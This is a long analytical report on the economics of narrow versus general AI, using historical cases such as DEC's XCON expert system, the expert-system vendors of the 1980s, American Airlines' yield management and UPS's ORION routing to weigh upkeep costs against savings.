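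Barnett still expected specialized products, because a general model costs more to run than a smaller one compressed for a single job. Translation might need very little of a general model's ability, whereas a chief executive's job might need all of it. How long the saving matters depends on prices, and Epoch AI observes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. On Barnett's account, Drexler could be right that products will be specialized but wrong about the industry behind them. Customers would buy thousands of narrow services, nearly all built from a few general models, and a flaw in one of those models could affect every product built on it. That would satisfy people who want limits on what a product may do, but not those who hope narrow products will make general models unnecessary.

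In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares the dispute to an old one about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation, as summarized in the business-history post *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration*, is that firms take in activities too costly to handle through contracts. Hanson adds activities that need tight coordination with a firm's main decisions. Everything else tends to be cheaper to buy from a specialist. He thinks Drexler's critics underestimate how much internal structure large systems need, just as beginners do in software.

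The analogy is useful, but a firm that enters a new line of business has to hire people for it, whereas a general model can often take on a new task at little extra cost. Model size and firm size are also separate, since a thousand small companies can rent the same model. Hanson's policy advice is awkward for some advocates of tool AI because he lists the fixed costs of complying with regulation among the things that make technology firms large. A safety case is one such cost, and a specialist with 20 customers has far fewer sales to spread it over than the owner of a general model.

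### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to change the economy. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and expect adoption to be slowest where errors do serious harm. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime, insurance claims or the mistreatment of children. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a few hand-picked features. Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They name safety as a major reason for this, because complex models can fail in ways that testers don't anticipate, as Epic's sepsis predictor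 did in hospitals.

Narrow, readable models have therefore kept many customers for decades without a ban on their rivals. This is encouraging for tool AI, though tight budgets and slow procurement may explain it as much as caution does. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on the reasons for the lag. They also do not endorse these systems, since the list comes from their paper *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their figures on general adoption are dated. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours, and companies did not yet sell agents that could finish a day's programming.

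They also doubt that general models remove the need for custom work. A social media feed runs on increasingly general machine learning, yet the surrounding product can take around a million lines of ordinary code. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so a supplier may have to learn it separately for each customer. If they are right, a general model could replace the predictive core of a narrow product, but the expensive custom part would still be needed.

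Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of Gwern's argument about autonomy. They write that if a person must approve every action, that person usually ends up approving actions without real scrutiny, or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cutoffs, reversible actions and systems that refer uncertain cases to a person. Many systems under such supervision would still be agents, since nobody approves each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to be the main force keeping these systems under control, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business.

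Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can also keep companies from competing by neglecting safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed this way, and they stopped when governments made them bear the cost of accidents. Among driverless-car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety partly explains these outcomes, although so few companies in one industry can't establish that. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

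Barnett and colleagues expect rules to delay, but not prevent, the use of a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Governments could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas were available, but several countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like an exception, which they explain by the decades it would take to produce benefits. This argument is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say afterward that the benefits of a technology that stayed restricted were too small or too slow to arrive.

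The two sets of examples also concern different kinds of rules. Steamboat and meatpacking laws changed how companies made products they could still sell, whereas encryption controls tried to stop people from getting a product. Tegmark's safety standards resemble the steamboat laws, and Aguirre's prohibition on full AGI is closer to the encryption controls. Delay may also be enough for advocates who see tool AI as an interim solution.

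### Five disputed questions

Whether there is an industry to protect depends on upkeep and profit. Hanson's reasoning suggests that specialists will keep any task that customers can easily buy under contract, and Barnett's suggests that the owner of a general model can undercut them on development. Neither estimates the cost of keeping a narrow system correct. Drexler's market of services looks plausible if vendors' upkeep cost per customer falls as they add customers, and if owners are still renewing after ten years. If every site needs its own engineers, as the trucking firm's depots might, the market will attract few investors.

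The dispute about verification is over who would pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect buyers to avoid poorly controlled AI, while Tegmark wants governments to demand quantitative guarantees. Evidence that buyers pay extra for a documented failure rate when no law or insurer requires one would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If buyers pay extra only when a regulator requires it, being easy to check does little to help sell a tool.

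The best evidence on whether general models displace narrow ones will come from customers who already pay for a general model and could use it for the same job under the same supervision. Drexler expects these customers to keep buying specialized services, while Ngo expects a unified system to eventually outcompete them. If most of the specialized services that survive are adaptations of a general model, Barnett's version of Drexler's view is the accurate one.

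Drift toward autonomy is easiest to judge in work where speed matters little. Drexler sees little incentive for organizations to hand over strategic decisions to AI. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. If firms kept paying people to make large decisions after cheaper and equally accurate automation became legal, that would support Drexler. Records of how often reviewers reject or change a recommendation would be much better evidence than job titles, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds has already given up the decision.

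A hard test of whether rules work is a market where the banned product would have given its users a large, immediate advantage and no legal substitute came close. Barnett and colleagues would be wrong if companies in such a market obeyed the ban for decades and the business did not move abroad. If companies relabeled the product, or foreign suppliers took the customers within a few years, tool AI could not rely on rules and would have to compete on price and quality.

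## Expert systems: could bespoke knowledge pay for its upkeep?

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, let customers choose nearly every part of a machine, so most orders were unique. Staff had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and draw a diagram for the assemblers. DEC tried several times to write an ordinary program for this job and failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built an expert system called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON. XCON became one of the best-known expert systems in business, and enough figures survive to compare its upkeep with its savings.

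### How XCON worked and grew

McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes a program with a set of if-then rules and a working memory that held descriptions of the parts on the order and the configuration so far. On each cycle, an interpreter found the rules whose conditions were true and applied one, which changed the working memory and so made other rules applicable. If several rules applied, it generally chose the one that took more of the facts into account. For example, one rule applied when the program had picked a terminal connector to install and had found a circuit board with enough free slots for it, after which the program checked for space on the outside panel. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and the rules were specific enough that the program never had to undo a choice.

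McDermott wrote rules for a single computer model, the VAX-11/780, while a colleague worked on a program with general knowledge of computer architecture. McDermott's approach was the practical one at the time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large applications, and that only researchers used them. But XCON's rules described DEC's catalog rather than electronics in general, so new products kept requiring new rules.

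| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested for regular use |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite that removed duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's American assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of additions |

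The first five figures come from McDermott and from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which DEC's staff helped to write. McDermott was surprised that special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

The program also did worse in use than in testing. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and DEC decided the program was ready. Managers expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long. From May to December 1980, however, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size. Three were faults in the rules or the parts database, and the other two were bad input and mistaken complaints. On those figures, about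 a quarter of orders had a real fault. McDermott attributed the gap to testing on only 50 orders, a tiny fraction of those possible.

One complaint was about a feature that worked as DEC had specified. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of all orders. But a plant that received an incomplete order would build what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use a diagram that included the additions. Because the specification didn't fit the way the plants worked, the developers had to add some 50 rules to produce a second diagram without the extra parts.

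### The cost of changing half the rules every year

Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain. McDermott had been more optimistic in 1981, when he wrote that the developers had added large new abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. But in a comment on Software Memories, a reader who claims to have helped move XCON into DEC recalled that new rules would send the program into a loop and McDermott would spend hours finding the cause. The comment was written decades later, but DEC's decision to rewrite the program suggests that such problems had become serious by 1987.

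Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. McDermott's figures give a rough idea of how many engineers that would take. The first 750 rules took a little less than one person-year, and at that pace 3,100 would take about four. But that was an expert working on a small program. DEC's own group, set up in 1980, had five people to maintain and develop the rules, or one for every 170 rules by the end of that year. At the same ratio, 6,200 rules would need about 36 people.

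At a 2018 meeting of the industry's pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded two expert-system companies, said that DEC had spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, to maintain XCON because the company's products kept changing (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). Assuming an engineer cost DEC $100,000 a year with overhead, that would pay for 27 engineers. Each would have changed about 115 rules a year, or a little over two a week, at roughly $870 per rule.

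The reported savings were much larger. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and people estimated that it saved DEC $25 million a year. According to course notes from the University of Auckland, DEC itself claimed about $40 million. Feigenbaum's upkeep figure is 11% of the lower estimate and 7% of the higher. Both estimates are secondhand, and DEC, which sold computers for AI work, had a reason to estimate high. They may also leave out the cost of building and rewriting the program. Even so, the margin is wide. The whole group had 12 members in 1980, including people who collected parts data and managed the system's use. If it had grown in proportion to the program, 6,200 rules would have required 88 people and $8.8 million a year, about a third of the lower savings estimate.

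XCON therefore very probably paid for its upkeep, but it had an unusually large number of orders to spread the cost over. If it processed 80,000 orders in about six years, it averaged about 13,000 a year, and upkeep cost about $200 per order against savings of about $1,900. These figures are rough because the number of orders was probably growing. The cost of upkeep depends mainly on how fast the products change, while the savings depend on how often the company uses the system. A manufacturer with an equally complicated and changeable catalog but only 1,000 orders a year would therefore have faced much the same upkeep, saved only $1.9 million, and lost money.

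DEC also had to train the people who did this work. Polit wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of DEC's first maintainers had no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. They then had no time to maintain a second system, XSEL, which helped salespeople assemble orders. DEC responded by giving each new maintainer about a year of training, made up of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. A large company could afford this for a program that was central to its manufacturing, but few departments could do the same for a program of 200 rules.

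XCON was built around DEC's catalog, so even with good maintenance it could last only as long as DEC's products. DEC declined in the 1990s, and Compaq bought it in 1998. XCON's end is therefore weak evidence that it had stopped being worth its upkeep.

### How long other systems lasted

Most expert systems did not last nearly as long. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987), written by the team that maintained the system, describes it as one of very few rule-based systems ever to go into operation. The best evidence on systems that did reach users is Gill's telephone survey, which found that about a third of the cataloged systems from 1987 were still thriving in 1992. If owners gave up systems at a steady rate, they abandoned about 20% of the remaining ones each year, and half were gone in a little over three years.

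That rate helps explain why buyers were impatient. A buyer with a one-in-five chance of losing the system each year has good reason to discount savings in year five. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, recalled at the 2018 meeting that chief executives wanted their money back within a year, or sometimes six months.

Gill attributed most of the systems' short lives to managerial causes rather than technical or economic failure, but two of those causes, the loss of developers and failed handovers to maintenance, are also problems of upkeep. A system can save far more than a maintainer's salary and still be abandoned because the only person who understood its rules took another job. Gill's results are therefore good evidence that many abandoned systems had been worth having, but not that upkeep was easy or cheap. They also suggest that several owners could share a maintenance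 team, so that no system depends on one employee.

The survey of 440 operational business systems gives a much more favorable impression, but it covered only systems in use. If a third of all systems survived, these 440 could be what remained of about 1,300, and the survey would look the same. Reports written soon after installation would also include the early savings but not the later years of maintenance.

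Some of the bias may run the other way, since companies also hid their successes. The blog Software Memories recalls a United Airlines employee who told a small conference in 1984 that an in-house system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The blogger thought the figure was a mistake, but others at the conference took it seriously. The airline didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

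Gill's catalog favored prominent systems, which would raise the survival rate. But it covered only the first wave, from the early and mid-1980s, when tools were immature and maintenance skills were scarce, so later systems may have lasted longer. Neither study can show the average return on an expert system, because the survey of 440 leaves out most failures and Gill's published summary reports survival rather than profit.

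People have reported very large returns from some individual systems. Denny Brown of Teknowledge, one of the main vendors, told the 2018 meeting about a system for the car-finance company GMAC, which had only two employees who could spot fraud or mismanagement in a dealer's books. Shortly before the test version was ready, a dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. When the developers ran the program on that dealer's earlier books, it found the problem in records from well before the bankruptcy. Brown did not say how many healthy dealers the program would have flagged, which would also affect its value.

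### Why the vendors struggled

The companies that sold expert-system tools did much worse than the best of their customers. Gill notes that analysts predicted a $4 billion market and that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller. In an MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) traced what happened to three of the leading vendors. The details on Syntelligence come from the 2018 meeting.

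| Vendor | Early business | Later business | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Consulting, then the general tools M.1 and S.1 | Consulting, then other software | Lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988, then merged; profitable by the end of 1994 |
| IntelliCorp | Genetics software, then the general tool KEE | Business-planning software | Nearly $1 million profit on revenue of $22 million in 1989; no profitable year in the following decade |
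| Inference | The general tool ART and custom applications | Call-center software | Went public in 1995 |
| Syntelligence | An expert-system tool | Software for financial risk managers | Its owners sold the company |

The founders at the meeting disagreed about what had gone wrong. Feigenbaum blamed management, saying that AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives and that IntelliCorp had gone through five chief executives in a few years. Peter Friedland, another IntelliCorp founder, thought that a leader as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison could have kept any of the companies alive. But the historian Thomas Haigh pointed out that relational databases would have made somebody a billionaire even without Ellison. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, added that the people who sold tools for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, yet their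 market faded at about the same time. Bad management may explain why some vendors did worse than others, but not why none of them became large.

Brad Allen of Inference put more weight on government money. The company was taking in $1 million a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were early adopters and many had federal funds. Fritz Kunze, who sold a version of the programming language Lisp, said in another session of the meeting that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had told defense contractors to buy Lisp workstations (also in Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). Phillips supports Allen's explanation, since Inference had less DARPA work than its rivals and coped better when the money ran out. However, all of Inference's profit from 1988 to 1990 came from consulting. Government money seems to have hidden weak private demand for a few years, but not to have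 caused it.

Allen also said that once customers had tried the technology, they often decided it was too expensive or they could do the work themselves. The inference engine was not hard to copy. NASA needed a version of ART for ordinary computers, so it built a clone called CLIPS and licensed it cheaply. Teknowledge sold M.1 for $12,000 and then lost customers to VP-Expert, which cost $99. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees sat through most of a one-day tutorial in the mid-1980s and said they could put the whole thing inside their own product.

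Customers found it hard to fill the engine with knowledge. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take back to America, and the answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Brown said that Teknowledge had needed people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford to build its successful applications. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested that the tools gave little help with the main problem. Feigenbaum agreed, saying, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

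Knowledge capture explains more of the commercial record than the other causes do. Vendors sold the part of the system that was easy to copy and left customers to supply the expensive part, the knowledge. Customers without the skills to do this had to hire consultants, and those with the skills didn't need to keep paying a vendor. Harmon himself thought companies had never wanted many expert systems and, decades later, still weren't asking for them. Most of the founders disagreed. They had an interest in believing the market existed, but their examples of profitable systems show there was some demand, though it may have been too scattered across unrelated problems to support a large company.

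### From general tools to single applications

The toolmakers had planned to write one piece of software and sell it to everyone. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so gross margins can be very high. But the tools, Phillips found, were too complicated for customers to use without months of help. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge got half its sales from services and only a quarter from software. A consulting firm's revenue grows only as fast as it can hire people, so investors kept pressing the vendors for products.

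A vendor that specialized in a single application could lower its cost per customer by collecting the knowledge once and selling it many times. Suppose it costs $1 million to capture the knowledge for a job and $500,000 to fit the system to each customer. The first customer costs the vendor $1.5 million, but if 20 customers in the same trade can use the same knowledge, the average cost falls to $550,000. The vendor can spread the cost of upkeep in the same way if one change to the rules serves all 20. A general toolmaker that moves from a bank to a factory to a hospital has to capture new knowledge each time.

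Inference sold both custom systems and a program that many companies could use. It built a system for American Express that helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. According to Phillips, the first prototype had 520 rules and took six months, and the productivity savings alone gave American Express an annual return of 45–67% on its investment. The system was an excellent purchase, but it was a custom project that took a lot of consulting. Inference's later program for call centers was easy to install and maintain, and it met a need that many companies shared. In 1995, after moving its general tools into a separate company, Inference took the call-center business public.

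Specializing didn't guarantee success. Palladian sold financial and operations software to corporations, and Applied Expert Systems sold software for financial planners. Both wrote their products in Lisp for specialized computers, which customers were reluctant to buy. When Palladian got into trouble, another vendor bought its operations program for $30,000 and couldn't make it work in its existing form. Syntelligence had customers in finance. By Friedland's account, it also had plenty of money, but its chief executive spent it on the wrong things. Its founder, Peter Hart, told one of the historians at the meeting that the knowledge in its systems never got back to universities or other companies after the sale, and later developers had to work much of it out again. If the supplier of a carefully checked AI tool failed, its customers could lose the evidence and expertise behind the tool.

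### What survived as business rules

Rule engines outlived most of the market for expert systems. Harmon said several old vendors spent the 1990s looking for a new business and found it in "business rules", the procedures that banks and government agencies have already written down in manuals. Neuron Data started with an expert-system tool for the Macintosh and became the largest seller of AI tools, with more than 10,000 licensees, by making software that other programs could include. It then moved into business rules and, according to Software Memories, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac.

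These products avoided the most expensive step, because a developer doesn't have to draw out an expert's unspoken judgment if a bank's lawyers have already written the policy. The bank also has to keep that policy up to date whether or not it owns a rule engine, so part of the upkeep is already in its budget. The upkeep can still require a large staff, and the engine doesn't prevent the bank from applying a bad policy. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo employed a team of 300 to manage rules across the company, and he remarked that this had obviously not done the bank much good.

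This outcome is better for users than for specialist vendors. Rules that people can read and change remain in wide use, in systems with narrow jobs and little autonomy. But the rule engine is now often a component of a larger product, and its price is a small part of what the customer spends on the rules. An advocate of tool AI could count this as a success for the technology, but it gives little reason to expect that a similar product would attract the investment that now goes into general models.

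### Was narrowness the problem?

The broader products did not do better, as they should have if narrowness caused the decline. KEE, ART and S.1 were general tools usable in almost any field, and their makers gave them up or moved on to other products. Inference did better once it sold an application for one purpose. Red Pepper, which made a scheduling system, found large customers and sold itself to the software company PeopleSoft. But Syntelligence and Palladian were also narrow, and they failed. With so few companies, breadth doesn't separate the successes from the failures, and none of them was competing with a general model that could do the customer's job without a knowledge engineer.

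Narrowness limited how many customers could share the cost of upkeep. According to Feigenbaum's notes for the meeting, a system that was too broad was not powerful enough, and one that was too narrow had too few users. This problem is less severe when many people need the same knowledge. Friedland mentioned TurboTax, the American tax-preparation program, as a consumer product in the same tradition. Tax rules change every year, but a single revision serves every customer who files under them. XCON's catalog also changed constantly, and DEC could justify the cost of keeping up only because it used the same rules on thousands of orders.

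Narrow systems also failed badly on problems just outside their subject. The reader who had worked on XCON later competed against expert systems for diagnosing computer network faults. Those systems were slow, and they gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their knowledge because they could not detect that the problems were outside it. Developers could add rules for each new case, as they did at DEC, but that made the system larger and increased its upkeep. With a bespoke system, one customer's budget has to cover all of that cost.

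## Operations research: where optimization made money and who kept it

Operations research divides its work much as the expert-system industry did. One company sells the same solver, the program that searches for the best plan, to airlines, refiners and hospitals. A consultant or the customer's own staff usually writes the model of each customer's problem. Gurobi, a solver maker, describes its product by the kinds of mathematics it handles, such as linear and mixed-integer programming, rather than by industry. American Airlines buys Xpress, a solver from FICO, and according to FICO uses it throughout the company to run its own applications.

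### What a solver can prove

Suppose a factory makes x thousand pairs of running shoes and y thousand pairs of boots, and earns $3 on each pair of shoes and $2 on each pair of boots. It can assemble 4,000 pairs in total. It has six rolls of leather, and a thousand pairs of shoes take one roll while a thousand pairs of boots take three. It expects to sell no more than 3,000 pairs of running shoes. The model is:

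Maximize 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0

The plan x = 3, y = 1 respects every limit and gives 11, or $11,000. To prove that no plan does better, multiply the three limits by 2, 0 and 1 and add them up:

2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1(x) = 3x + 2y ≤ 2·4 + 0·6 + 1·3 = 11

The multipliers are a certificate of optimality. The solver finds them as it works, and anyone can check them by arithmetic without trusting the solver. The same method works for every linear program that has a best plan. For profits c and limits Ax ≤ b, any multipliers λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ ≥ c prove that no plan can earn more than λ·b.

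If customers want only 2,000 pairs of running shoes, the proof is still correct, because it concerns a model in which they want 3,000. But a factory that follows the plan will have 1,000 pairs left over and earn at most $8,000, minus what it spent making the unsold pairs. With the right figure, the solver would have chosen 2,000 pairs of shoes and about 1,333 pairs of boots, for a profit of about $8,667, and it would have proved that plan optimal too. The factory's managers need sales data to know which proof applies.

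### Yield management at American Airlines

Airlines use yield management to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. Business travelers tend to book late and pay more, so an airline that fills a plane with early discount bookings loses those higher fares. *Yield Management in the Airline Industry* (Donovan, 2005) works through an example with a 156-seat plane, a discount fare of $250 and a full fare of $399. Selling the next seat at a discount brings in $250 for certain. Holding it brings in, on average, $399 multiplied by the probability that a full-fare passenger will want it. The airline should hold seats until that probability falls below about 63%. Given the past demand in the example, it should hold 80 seats and offer 76 at a discount.

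American had to do this for thousands of flights with many fares and connecting passengers, and it began researching the problem in the early 1960s. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) explains that the problem was too large to solve at once, so the airline's analysts split it into overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management, and combined the answers. The best answers to the separate parts may not produce the best overall plan, so the split gave up some of the certainty that a solver can offer. American still estimated the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and expected it to continue at more than $500 million a year.

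The size of American Airlines' operations research group gives a rough ceiling on the labor cost of yield management. INFORMS's *American Airlines*, a history by the operations research society, reports that the group had 13 people in 1982, about 75 in 1987 and about 700 by 1992. If all 700 had worked on yield management, at $100,000 each, they would have cost $70 million a year, or 15% of its average annual benefit. But many of them worked on other things. The group's crew-scheduling improvements saved over $20 million a year, and its system for allocating landing slots brought in an estimated $17 million, both far less than yield management.

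The $1.4 billion is the airline's own estimate, in a paper that won the society's annual prize for applied work. It measures added revenue, some of which came from passengers who would otherwise have paid less, so it overstates what the system added to the economy as a whole.

Analysts could change the system's decisions. By 1988, according to Donovan, the software picked out problem flights, and analysts corrected them with a program that could analyze and re-optimize a single flight. Their productivity rose by 30%. American Airlines still employs yield management analysts to adjust the seat inventory for each part of the network, according to its job notice *Analyst/Sr Analyst, Revenue Management Market Analysis*.

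These analysts did not quickly catch the system's most expensive known mistake. In the spring of 1988 American installed a new version that stopped selling discount tickets too early, and travelers presumably went to other airlines for cheaper fares. American lost up to $50 million in potential revenue, according to a newspaper story reprinted in RISKS Digest (1988). The fault lasted 30 to 60 days, until somebody noticed that discount sales were very different from those in earlier quarters. The reader who submitted the story warned that lost "potential" revenue is a doubtful quantity. If the figure is roughly right, finding the fault within a week would have saved about $40 million.

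### Ten years of work on UPS's routes

UPS's routing system, ORION, gives each of the company's 55,000 U.S. drivers an order for their 140 to 160 stops. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how UPS built it over nearly ten years. UPS employees wrote the paper, and it won the same prize as American's, but it is unusually frank about what went wrong.

The model contains a variable xᵢⱼ that equals 1 if the driver goes straight from stop i to stop j and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the order that minimizes

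travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for unfamiliar order

where the travel cost is the sum of Cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all pairs of stops. A solver could in principle find the best route and prove it, but in UPS's tests this took too long. The final list of packages is known only when the van is full, and the driver leaves immediately. One idle minute per driver per day would cost UPS about $15 million a year. The developers therefore wrote their own heuristic, a method that finds good routes quickly without proving that they are the best. So the most celebrated recent success in the field has no certificate of optimality.

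The first version had no penalty for putting stops in an unfamiliar order, and it failed. Its routes were low-cost on paper, but they changed from day to day and didn't match how the van was loaded, so drivers would have had to hunt for packages. Some commercial customers would have received their deliveries at the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting from them. The maps were also wrong in places. Testers followed the routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. UPS gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

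The team then found that in about a century of delivering packages, nobody at UPS had written down what made a route good. They spent months building routes by hand for a single driver's territory and arguing over the results. Eventually they added limits on how far a customer's stop could move from its usual place in the delivery order, and penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

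Preparing the routes took even more labor. Staff had to correct the maps and data for each one and train the people who would use it. This took about 17 days per route at first, which made the project hard to justify, but better tools cut that to six. At six days each, 55,000 routes require 330,000 days of work, or about 1,300 person-years. If each person cost UPS $100,000 a year, that comes to $132 million, about 45% of the $295 million UPS spent developing and deploying ORION. At 17 days, preparation alone would have cost more than the whole project did.

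By December 2015 ORION had saved $320 million, so UPS had recovered its money about seven years after the first trial at a package center. Few of the chief executives who wanted expert systems to pay off within a year would have waited that long. UPS expected the full system to save $300–400 million every year, and a group that reported to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project verified the estimates. The expected cut in mileage gives a similar figure. ORION was to cut 100 million miles a year, which is about seven miles per driver per working day. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that cutting one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year, so cutting seven would be worth about $350 million.

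Upkeep looks affordable at this scale. ORION's central support staff of 100 would cost about $10 million a year on the same assumption, or around 3% of the savings. This estimate excludes the two data centers and the planners' time.

Planners and drivers kept some control over the routes. Planners could change how closely a route had to follow the usual order and add a time buffer where traffic was bad. UPS required drivers to take two simulated rides before expecting them to follow the program. Transport Topics reports that the company still encouraged them to use their own judgment in some circumstances. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers could do better than ORION, but don't report how often drivers departed from its routes or whether doing so helped.

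### What the sellers earned

American and UPS built their systems themselves, so they had no vendor to share the gains with. Airlines that bought a yield management system from a vendor also kept most of the gains. Around 1995, Gallacher reported in the trade magazine *Airline Business* that the latest systems cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The Scandinavian airline SAS, which had helped develop its own system, was gaining up to $75 million a year. An airline that paid $10 million and gained $75 million a year would have recovered the price in less than two months. One consultant knew of no investment that would bring most airlines a higher return.

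Competition limited what sellers could charge for a product that valuable, since several vendors offered similar systems, each claiming that its own was the only true version. SAS sold its system to the computer company Unisys in return for royalties, partly because it expected rivals to reach the market soon. The gains were also much smaller for small airlines. In one of Gallacher's examples, an airline with $50 million in revenue spends $500,000 and gains 1% of revenue, so it takes a year to recover the cost. More than half of the world's airlines had revenue below $300 million, which limited how much a vendor could earn by selling to all of them.

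The largest seller to come out of this business began as a department of one of the users, American Airlines. The group started taking outside clients around 1992, including Qantas, Amtrak and the French railways, and moved into hotels, rental cars and cruises. By 1999, INFORMS reports, it had thousands of employees and hundreds of clients. It had become part of Sabre, the airline's subsidiary, which separated from the airline in 2000. The group had an advantage over the expert-system start-ups because its first customer had paid it for decades to learn the industry's problems, but it still needed a great many people to grow.

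Companies that sold solvers survived but remained modest in size. According to IT Jungle (2008), the French company ILOG bought the maker of CPLEX, one of the best-known solvers, after going public in 1997, and sold it alongside business-rule and graphics software. By mid-2008 ILOG had about 3,000 customers and annual sales of $181 million, or roughly $60,000 per customer. CRN's *IBM To Acquire Business Rules Software Developer ILOG* reported that IBM then agreed to buy the whole company for $340 million, less than twice its annual sales. UPS expected ORION to save it about that much in a single year.

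The French blog Opinions Libres (2008) attributed the low price to problems that most makers of software components face: their products are hard to market, sales can take a long time, and economies of scale are not always as good as for finished applications. The consultants who build models with a solver may collect more from the same customer. *BPM Tie-up Craze Claims IBM, Ilog*, a news report on the deal, mentions that IBM already had optimization consultants who relied heavily on ILOG's products. They came from PricewaterhouseCoopers' consulting business, which IBM had bought for $3.5 billion, ten times the price of ILOG. That business did much besides optimization, so the comparison shows only how much larger the market for advice was.

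Gurobi competes with CPLEX, and its owners evidently think it is worth keeping. The private equity firm Thompson Street Capital Partners bought it in 2017 and moved it into a new fund in 2024, with money for further growth (Thompson Street Capital Partners, 2024). Gurobi's founders and managers also invested, and the company had more than 1,200 customers at the time. Another private equity firm bought AIMMS, which sells modeling and supply-chain planning software, in June 2025 on undisclosed terms (MergerLinks, *GRO completed the acquisition of AIMMS*, 2025).

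Solver makers probably did better than the makers of expert-system tools because their engine was harder to copy. NASA could clone an inference engine cheaply, but building a faster solver takes years of mathematical work, and customers can measure the difference in speed on their own problems. Improvements to a solver also benefit every customer, unlike improvements to UPS's maps, which benefit only UPS.

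A vendor could try to sell the bespoke part to smaller firms. ORION's expected savings are roughly $5,500–7,300 per driver per year. At that rate, a delivery firm with 100 drivers would save about $550,000–730,000 a year. It could easily afford the roughly $240,000 needed to prepare its routes, but not the other $163 million that UPS spent. A vendor would need hundreds of such firms, with problems similar enough to share an algorithm, to spread that cost as widely as UPS did.

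### i2 and Nike

Supply-chain vendors tried to sell finished planning applications to many manufacturers. One of the leading vendors was i2 Technologies, whose software helped companies forecast demand and decide what to make. Nike started using it in 2000 and ended up with too few of some styles and too many of others, including 5 million pairs for which it had no orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*. In early 2001 Nike blamed i2's software for $80–100 million in lost revenue. Its chairman, Phil Knight, asked, "This is what we get for our $400 million?", a remark that eWeek and many others repeated. But i2 did not receive $400 million, which was the reported cost of a larger project. The software was only one part of that project, as CFO magazine noted.

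i2 replied that the trouble lay mostly in connecting its software to the systems of suppliers and customers. Nike's later account in CIO's *Nike Rebounds* supports both sides. The software was slow and had bugs, but it was also poorly integrated, and Nike's planners had started using it without enough training. Nike had 27 order-management systems around the world by 1998, CIO reports, all of them highly customized. A standard product had to work with all this, so much of the job was bespoke whatever the license said.

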